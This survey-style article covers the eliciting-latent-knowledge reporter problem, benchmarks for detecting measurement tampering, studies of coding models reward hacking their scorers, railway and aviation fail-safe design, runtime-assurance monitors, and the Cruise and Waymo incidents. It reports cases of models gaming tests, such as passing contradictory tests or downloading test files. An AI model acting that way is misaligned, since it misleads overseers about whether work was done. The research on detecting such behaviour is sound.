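People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter would give the same answers on those cases. One translates the predictor's information into human terms. The other calculates what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers differ only when a plan fools people.

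| Case | Translator's answer | Answer of the reporter that imitates people |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, video shows it | Present | Present |
| Diamond gone, video shows an empty stand | Gone | Gone |
| Diamond gone, video shows a convincing fake | Gone | Present |

Only the first two rows can supply reliable training data. If people mislabel even a few cases like those in the third row, the reporter that imitates people fits the data better than the honest one.

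Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the translator, such as penalising complicated reporters, since imitating a person requires a full model of human reasoning. But if the predictor describes the world atom by atom, translating its calculations into "the diamond is in the room" may be even more complicated. In the worst case, the predictor may have no part that clearly corresponds to a diamond, which is a more severe form of Hibbard's matching problem.

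The Alignment Research Center, which published the problem, uses a deliberately strict test. A proposal fails if the researchers can describe one plausible case where it would not work. The problem therefore shows that nobody can yet guarantee an honest reporter, though ordinary training might still produce one. The center ran a contest for solutions in early 2022, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, mostly in prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. It has since described a more basic mathematical question as an open problem central to its approach.

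### Tests for detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault example into something researchers can test. The paper defines measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. The team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built four datasets in which all the measurements can be positive even though the desired outcome did not occur, which they call a fake positive.

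| Dataset | Measurements | Actual question | Training examples | Share of fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed contents of a simulated vault | Is the diamond still there? | 25,000 in each of eight versions | 8% |
| Generated stories | Results of an auditor's three checks | Did the AI in the story reach its profit target? | 3,825 | 13% |
| Text properties | Three properties of an edited text | Did the original text meet a given condition? | 5,313 | 2% |
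| Function correctness | Results of 5 to 10 tests | Is the program correct? | 113,560 | 4.5% |

In one vault example, a short program removes the diamond, leaves a rock of the same hardness and alters the vault's functions to return the right shine and contents, so all three measurements are positive. In an example from the function dataset, a program should add two numbers, and the tests check that 1 + 1 gives 2 and that 2 + 2 gives 4. A program that doubles the first number passes both tests.

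Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, in which they sometimes do not. The detector never receives the true answers for the untrusted part. Roger and colleagues score a detector by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake positive. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They compare the detector with one trained on the true answers, which would not be available in practice.

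One of the more successful methods, probing for evidence of tampering, uses cases where the measurements disagree. If a thief fakes the diamond's hardness but forgets its shine, the two measurements conflict. The researchers train a small classifier on a language model's internal values to recognise such conflicts, then use it to look for the same signs of tampering when all the measurements agree. The method needs some tampering attempts to fail visibly, so it would be of little use on a system that only tampered when it could do it perfectly.

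On the vault data, four methods beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues write in one place that none of the four came close to the detector trained on the true answers, and in another that all four did, so the size of the remaining gap is unclear. Probing for evidence of tampering did best on the stories but was far from perfect, while some simpler methods tended to rate the fakes above the real successes. No method made much progress on the function data, which most resembles a problem developers already face.

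The researchers created the false measurements themselves instead of training an AI system to tamper. Their results therefore show how well a detector finds known kinds of deception, but a system that learned to tamper might leave different signs.

Later work has looked for unusual internal processing in general. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that their detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They suggest such detectors may be useful where the stakes are low. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes checking whether a new output depends on the same learned parameters as outputs from a trusted set. This still requires examples in which people know the model behaved normally.

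### Models that satisfy the scorer

AI models that write software provide evidence from systems already in use. A scorer, usually a set of automated tests, marks the model's work. Reward hacking means getting a good mark without doing the intended task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 eventually did this in every run of one research task. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common in the RE-Bench set of tasks as in the HCAST set. METR suggests that this may be because models could see the entire scoring function in RE-Bench, though the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

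It is often hard to prove that a model exploited the scorer. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this difficulty by using coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. For example, if the instructions require 2 + 2 to give 4 but the test checks for 5, a program can pass only by violating the instructions. The leading models frequently passed such tests, and stronger models generally did so more often.

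*EvilGenie* (2025), by contrast, found that Anthropic's reasoning models reward-hacked less as they became more capable. The two findings are compatible because *EvilGenie* used problems that models could solve. A more skilled cleaning robot can have more reason to clean honestly, but skill cannot help it with a stain that nothing removes. *EvilGenie* also found far more reward hacking on ambiguous problems, and it does not rule out that the reward hacking has merely moved to harder tasks.

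*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gives some support to that possibility. It tested eight models on twenty coding tasks, with three runs each, and more of the models tended to try cheating on tasks near the limit of what they could solve. It also concludes that earlier problems with Claude, Anthropic's model family, no longer occur in recent versions. Twenty tasks are a narrow basis for such a broad conclusion, especially if the behaviour depends on difficulty.

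Telling a model not to reward hack may not be enough to stop it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports a test in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended. The request clearly didn't solve the problem, but the result doesn't show that it made matters worse. With 20 runs of each prompt, for instance, the difference would be only three runs.

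A high score can also be wrong without any tampering. MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, recounts how an OpenAI reward model, a program that scores answers during training, gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models that OpenAI trained with it learned to mention these creatures, and their answers then became training data for new models. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes deliberate exploitation from passes that a weak scorer grants by mistake. In one clear case of exploitation, an agent downloaded the exact test file from a public website. The score is wrong whether the agent exploited the test or the scorer made a mistake, but counting every undeserved pass as cheating would exaggerate how often agents cheat.

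Designers can make a scorer harder to fool. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, treats the agent's code as potentially hostile. Its scorer rebuilds the program from the source files and runs it under an account that can neither read the expected answers nor change the score. It also includes tests that a trivial program would fail. One checks that certain programs stop with an error, so software that never reports errors fails it. The benchmark's designers also attacked their own scorer during development.

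Such precautions matter even if a model does not set out to find a weakness. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models work with files and tools, and their system prompt does not mention evaluation or oversight. A model can still find a flaw in a parser, a metadata file or a benchmark script while exploring the files for its task.

Training makes a weak scorer more harmful, because the model learns from each undeserved mark. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with scorers of different quality, then checked the results against the majority vote of a reference panel. The weak scorer agreed with the panel on 76–82% of judgements and the strong one on 92%. With the weak scorer, the model's panel score peaked at 0.293 after 200 training steps, while the weak scorer's own marks diverged from the panel's. With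 the strong scorer, the panel score was still rising when training ended at 0.316. The panel still rejected 15–28% of the points that the strong scorer newly awarded during training. The panel's vote is also a measurement of answer quality, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

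## What a system should do when it cannot trust its data

Sensors, models and scorers can all be wrong, and a system may detect this just when it has to act. Designers must decide in advance what the system will do when it has no data it can trust. Railway engineers stop the trains, which is one of the oldest solutions.

### Signals that fail to red

A relay is a switch that an electric current holds in position. In traditional railway signalling, a signal can show green only while its relay has current. If a wire breaks or the battery runs down, the relay loses current and the signal turns red. Nobody has to diagnose the fault first, because every loss of current has the same effect.

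Many railways detect trains with track circuits, which send a current along the rails of one section to a relay at the far end. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, the current no longer reaches the relay, and the signal protecting that section turns red. A broken rail or a dead power supply also interrupts the current and turns the signal red. The equipment treats the track as clear only while it receives positive evidence that it is. A camera system that treats the road as clear whenever it finds no obstacle relies instead on a lack of evidence that the road is blocked.

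A wrong-side failure is a fault that leaves signalling equipment in an unsafe state, such as a green light in front of an occupied track. Current from an unintended source can cause one. In 1988, a stray wire produced a false green signal at Clapham Junction in London, causing a collision that killed 35 people. In 2009, a metro train in Washington hit a stopped train, killing nine people. Preliminary findings suggested that a track circuit's transmitter had started to oscillate and that its signal had reached the receiver through the equipment cabinet. The receiver could then register the track as clear.

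Engineers can make such failures rarer by switching both the positive and the negative side of the relay's circuit. It then takes two stray connections to energise the relay falsely, which is much less likely unless damage to a single cable causes both.

A fail-safe design also cannot respond to a fault it receives no information about. In 2020, Italian maintenance workers left a faulty set of points in the wrong position and disconnected it from the signalling system. The first high-speed train of the morning got a green signal and derailed at about 180 mph, killing two people.

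### Where stopping is dangerous

Turning a signal red works because a stopped train is usually safe, especially if other signals protect it from behind. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that no single response is safe in every situation. A robot that is balancing, carrying a load or touching a person can cause harm if it stops immediately. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of a car stopping in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. An airliner in flight cannot stop at all, and a lander can hover only until its fuel runs out.

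Such a system can continue with reduced authority, switch to a backup controller, or carry out a planned manoeuvre that ends in a safer condition. For a car with a poor view, reducing authority mostly means slowing down. The distance it needs to stop is:

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Suppose a car starts braking 0.5 seconds after detecting an obstacle and decelerates at 6 m/s². If its sensors can reliably detect an obstacle 60 m away, it can drive at up to 24 m/s and still stop in time. If fog cuts that distance to 20 m, the limit falls to about 13 m/s. The car can keep going, but a driver behind who has not slowed down may hit it.

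The planned manoeuvre usually ends in what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, typically a stop at the side of the road. The name is misleading, because the remaining risk doesn't have to be the lowest available. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable, stopped condition intended to reduce the risk of a crash.

Törngren and colleagues propose two channels for an automated car. The nominal channel drives the car. If it has a critical error, a simpler safety supervisor takes over and brakes or steers the car to the roadside. They argue that two copies of the full driving system would not be enough. Like a pair of sensors, the copies could fail together or disagree, and engineers would still have to show that each one is safe. The supervisor is easier to verify because it has much less to do. If the supervisor fails, the car should also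 go to a minimal risk condition, since it would otherwise be driving without a backup.

### Runtime assurance in the F-16

Runtime assurance is a general version of this design. The best-known form, called Simplex, has four parts:

1. A complex controller does the normal work. It can be a neural network that nobody has proved safe.
2. A monitor checks whether the system is about to cross a safety limit.
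3. A switching rule determines when the complex controller loses control.
4. A simple backup controller, which engineers have verified, takes over and keeps the system safe.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup doesn't need the same abilities as the complex controller. A delivery robot's backup may only have to stop the robot, without knowing the delivery address. But the system has to switch while the backup can still succeed. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that the complex controller has more freedom when engineers can certify that the backup will recover from a larger set of states, or safe region. Their design has several backups and works out these regions for the current conditions while the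 robot is running.

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) follows the same pattern, with the pilot in place of the complex controller. According to *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for the US Air Force's magazine, the monitor predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares it with a digital terrain database. If a crash is likely, the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, the backup rolls the aircraft upright and pulls into a 5-G climb, in which lift reaches five times the aircraft's weight. It then returns control to the pilot.

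Some illustrative numbers show how the strength of the backup affects the switching rule. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 200 m/s, 60° below the horizontal. Rolling upright takes one second and costs 173 m of height. The aircraft then pulls out along a curve, and at constant speed it loses at most:

height lost = V² × (1 − cos 60°) / ((n − 1) × g)

V is the speed, n is the lift divided by the weight, and g is 9.81 m/s². With n = 5, the curve takes about 510 m, so the whole recovery takes 683 m. With n = 4, the whole recovery takes 853 m. The weaker backup would have to take control 170 m higher, so it would interrupt more dives from which the pilot was about to recover.

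Auto GCAS has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low or in close formation on purpose, and an unnecessary 5-G climb could cause an accident. The pilot can also override the system, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The limits on the redesigned MCAS similarly leave the 737 MAX's pilots able to control the nose.

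The system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real use, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.2%. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because it is older.

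In one case, a student fainted in a turn of more than 8 G. His jet fell from over three miles to below 4,400 ft while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system pulled the jet out less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground. Popular Science reports that two more pilots lost consciousness in Nevada in 2020, and that the system engaged at about 2,600 ft and 4,000 ft above the ground. These cases are strong evidence because the pilots could not have saved themselves. However, the totals come from organisations that developed the system, and they leave out how often it activated unnecessarily or failed to act.

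AFRL also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. A count of saves alone cannot confirm that figure, because calculating the actual percentage also requires the number of such crashes that still happened in aircraft with the system.

### Two driving experiments from 2026

Pulling up is almost always the right way for an aircraft to avoid the ground, but a car has no equivalent manoeuvre. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested how many unnecessary stops a safety monitor causes. They used the CARLA driving simulator and a neural network that drives from camera and lidar data.

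Their monitor detects obstacles with a simpler lidar program whose limits engineers can calculate. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if:

y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the program. With illustrative values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 m, the monitor is certain to detect a 0.7 m high obstacle from 60 m away, but a 0.3 m high obstacle only from 20 m away. Given the stopping distances calculated earlier, the guarantee holds at speeds up to 24 m/s for the taller obstacle and about 13 m/s for the lower one.

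The researchers compared three systems: the network alone, the network with the monitor, and the network with a monitor that also had the lane positions. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each system made ten runs with an obstacle in its own lane and ten with one in a neighbouring lane.

| System | Own lane: runs with a collision | Own lane: routes completed | Neighbouring lane: routes completed |
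|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With monitor | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With monitor and lane information | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No system hit the obstacle in the neighbouring lane. The basic monitor prevented every collision in the first test, but in the second it stopped nine of ten cars that were in no danger. With lane information, the monitor could often release the throttle instead of braking hard. Runs on the first route ended as soon as emergency braking stopped the car, so neither monitored car completed it.

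In a separate simulator, the monitor sent the missed obstacle's location to a different planner, so the planner could change lanes early. It completed 29 of 39 runs. These results suggest that a monitor is more useful if it can report what is wrong as well as take over. But all the obstacles were stationary and the CARLA roads had no other traffic, so an unnecessary stop could not cause a rear-end collision.

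*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) studies commands that are safe when issued but make the journey fail later. In the simulation, a faulty planner could skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste the car's limited fuel. Over 108 trials per method, the car succeeded in about 44% with no monitor and in the same share with a conventional Simplex monitor, which checked only for immediate driving dangers. A monitor that also predicted the effects on the journey raised this to 73%.

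When the monitor predicted four steps ahead instead of one, success rose from 52% to 72%, but predicting eight steps raised it only to 73%. The backup limited further improvement. It activated in all 30 failures that the researchers analysed for the new monitor, but could not rescue the journey. Late or missing detection contributed to only nine of these failures. Better detection therefore has limited value if the system has no good action to take afterwards.

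### Monitors that share the fault

A monitor can block a bad command from a complex controller, but it may not help if both receive the same bad data. AFRL notes that Auto GCAS relies on GPS and its terrain database. In the illustrative dive, the recovery needs 683 m of height. If the calculated altitude is 200 m too high, the system does not start the recovery until the aircraft is only 483 m above the ground, and the aircraft crashes even though the monitor, the switching rule and the backup all worked as designed.

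Bansal and colleagues prove a related result. Suppose the network's obstacle detector and the monitor both depend on the same earlier processing step. If that step and the detector are faulty, the fault can pass through the monitor as well and reach the car's final decision with the probability:

f₁ × f₃

Here f₁ is the chance that the detector's fault affects the decision if nothing stops it, and f₃ is the chance that the shared step's fault spreads to the monitor. With illustrative values of 0.9 and 0.8, the result is 72%. It would be zero with a working, separate monitor, so the researchers prohibit the monitor from using anything the detector depends on.

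They allow lane information because the obstacle detector doesn't use it. But the network finds lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so low sun or a dirty sensor might affect both. Their guarantee doesn't cover this case, because they assume that every sensor works. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) is more demanding and requires a safety case to analyse everything the two channels share, including sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory.

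Auto GCAS could, for example, compare its GPS altitude with a radio altimeter reading. If the two disagreed, it would usually be safer to pull up too early than too late, unless the jet was flying beneath another in close formation.

### The Cruise crash

A backup manoeuvre can cause harm if it starts from a wrong estimate. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 ft while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman reconstructed the events from a legal review and an engineering analysis that Cruise commissioned.

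| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the pedestrian will cross the taxi's lane; the taxi keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane; braking at this point would have avoided contact |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
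| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes the software slow the taxi to a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

The taxi stopped for only a twentieth of a second before pulling over. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the engineering firm Exponent found that the software pulled over because it had classified the frontal impact as a side collision. If it had classified the impact correctly, it would have made an emergency stop where it was. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the software also had the taxi's location wrong and did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

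Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so no fault alarm could have prevented the manoeuvre. Yet the taxi had evidence that something was wrong. It had tracked the pedestrian, though only intermittently in the last two seconds, and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout the event. The software did not connect this evidence with the person it had just lost track of. The Uber car in Tempe had a similar weakness, since its software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

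A much simpler check eventually stopped the taxi. One wheel spun faster than it should have because the trapped pedestrian was resisting the taxi's movement. The software detected that the taxi was not moving as commanded, though it never identified the cause. Without this check, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 ft.

The Nissan's driver caused the first collision and fled, but Koopman argues that the taxi should not have moved until it had located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it. He also recommends that robotaxis wait briefly for remote staff after any collision. In this crash, remote staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already moving. He suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly.

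California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that the regulator did so partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waiting for help can be the wrong response in other surroundings. On 20 December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at or near junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said its cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were late.

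Asking remote staff for confirmation is sensible when one car meets one broken light, but during the power cut many cars sent requests for the same reason at once and overloaded the staff. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and receive 50. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. Twice the staff could answer only 40 requests a minute, so the queue would still grow.

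Stopping also became more harmful as more cars did it. One stopped car may delay a few drivers, but dozens can block a district and hold up fire engines. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal this. To avoid it, the cars need a fallback that works without staff, such as crossing slowly after a full stop, and a limit on how many can wait in the same area.

### Handing control to a person

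Remote confirmation is a mild form of handover. A full handover gives a person complete control, often when the system's data is least reliable. It can work only if the person has time to notice the request, understand the situation and act.

Driving-simulator experiments with motorway handovers have recorded takeover times from about 2 seconds to more than 20. Motivation and surroundings affect these times, and drivers busy with another task tend to take longer. At 30 m/s, a car travels 60 m in 2 seconds and 600 m in 20. A car whose sensors reach only 60 m ahead therefore cannot rely on its driver to avoid an obstacle that has just appeared. Even with both hands on the wheel, the driver may not know what the car has missed.

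Taking over gets harder as the automation improves. People who only supervise a machine get less practice controlling it and fewer chances to understand it, and their attention fades when nothing goes wrong for a long time. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The safety driver in Tempe was looking at her phone, and the Air France 447 co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. The late and missing alerts in NHTSA's Tesla investigation would make taking over even harder.

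*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists information, time and authority as the things operators need to intervene effectively. Cruise's remote staff had video and sound within seconds but too little time to act. Koopman thinks a safety driver in the taxi could have prevented the dragging. This seems likely, since anyone on board would have felt the impact, but the Tempe crash shows that a person in the car may not be paying attention.

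Auto GCAS returns control more safely than Air France 447's computers did, because it first puts the aircraft on a safe path instead of handing over in the middle of the problem. A car could similarly start slowing down as soon as it detects a degraded sensor, and hand over only after the driver has shown they are ready. If the driver didn't respond, the car would continue to a safe stop. Under the usual classification of driving automation, highly and fully automated cars (levels 4 and 5) must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help.

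### What the standards ask for

Three standards deal with different parts of this problem. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers harm from malfunctions. Törngren and colleagues explain that these include random hardware faults, such as a failed chip, and systematic faults, such as a programming error. Manufacturers have to identify the hazards, grade them by risk and apply stricter development methods to the more serious ones. Törngren and colleagues expect an automated car's main driving function to fall into the strictest grade, which would be very hard to meet with opaque machine learning. The main function could have a lower grade if a monitor took over part of the safety requirement, but only if the manufacturer showed that the two were independent enough.

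ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm that can occur even when nothing has broken. Developers who follow it look for situations in which the function's design or performance is not good enough, reduce the risk, and search for dangerous situations they have not yet thought of. The standard applies, for example, to a camera dazzled by low sun. Koopman cites the standard in discussing the Cruise crash because the taxi did what its designers had programmed it to do.

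UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for its intended use. The standard does not prescribe a particular set of sensors or a single pass mark. A safety case for Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre would have needed evidence that the taxi could detect whether somebody was underneath it.

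Such an argument covers only the hazards its writers consider. Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through this kind of impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". A standard can require developers to look for unlikely events, but an independent reviewer may have to challenge their judgement about which ones matter.

### Choosing an action under doubt

None of these standards supplies a ready-made action for every doubtful reading. Earlier, the threshold F / (F + L) compared the harm of acting on a false alarm with the harm that acting would prevent. A system that can also wait, slow down or ask for help needs a longer procedure:

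1. List the conditions that could explain the data, including an unknown fault.
2. List the actions still available and estimate the harm of each one under each condition.
3. Exclude any action that has more than a very small chance of causing severe, irreversible harm, unless every alternative is at least as dangerous.
4. Choose the remaining action with the lowest expected harm. If two are close, take the one that is easier to undo.
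5. Set a deadline while the backup can still succeed, and act by then even if the doubt remains.
6. Check whether the action has the predicted effect, and stop or reverse it if not.

When a car has just stopped after a collision, its software might assign a 95% probability to a harmless side contact and a 5% probability to a person being under the car.

| Action | Harm after a side contact | Harm if a person is under the car | Expected harm |
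|---|---|---|---|
| Pull over immediately | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Stay and ask for help | 2 | 10 | 2.4 |

The car should stay where it is, even though the software estimates a 95% chance that pulling over would be harmless. On these numbers, pulling over has the lower expected harm only if the probability that a person is under the car is below about 0.2%. The decision is therefore the same whether that probability is 5% or 1%, but the designers need to make sure that the software can't report a near-zero probability just because it has lost track of somebody.

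The answer changes if the car has stopped on a level crossing and a train is coming. Staying then has a harm of about 1,000 whether or not somebody is underneath, so moving is better even with a 5% chance that somebody is. The software must estimate the car's surroundings correctly to detect this situation, and a location error like Cruise's could prevent that.

At a dark traffic light, the harm of waiting starts small and grows as traffic builds. The car can ask for help first, but it should have a deadline after which it acts alone. Edging forward is a good next step because the car can still stop if another driver doesn't give way, and it gains new information from how other drivers react.
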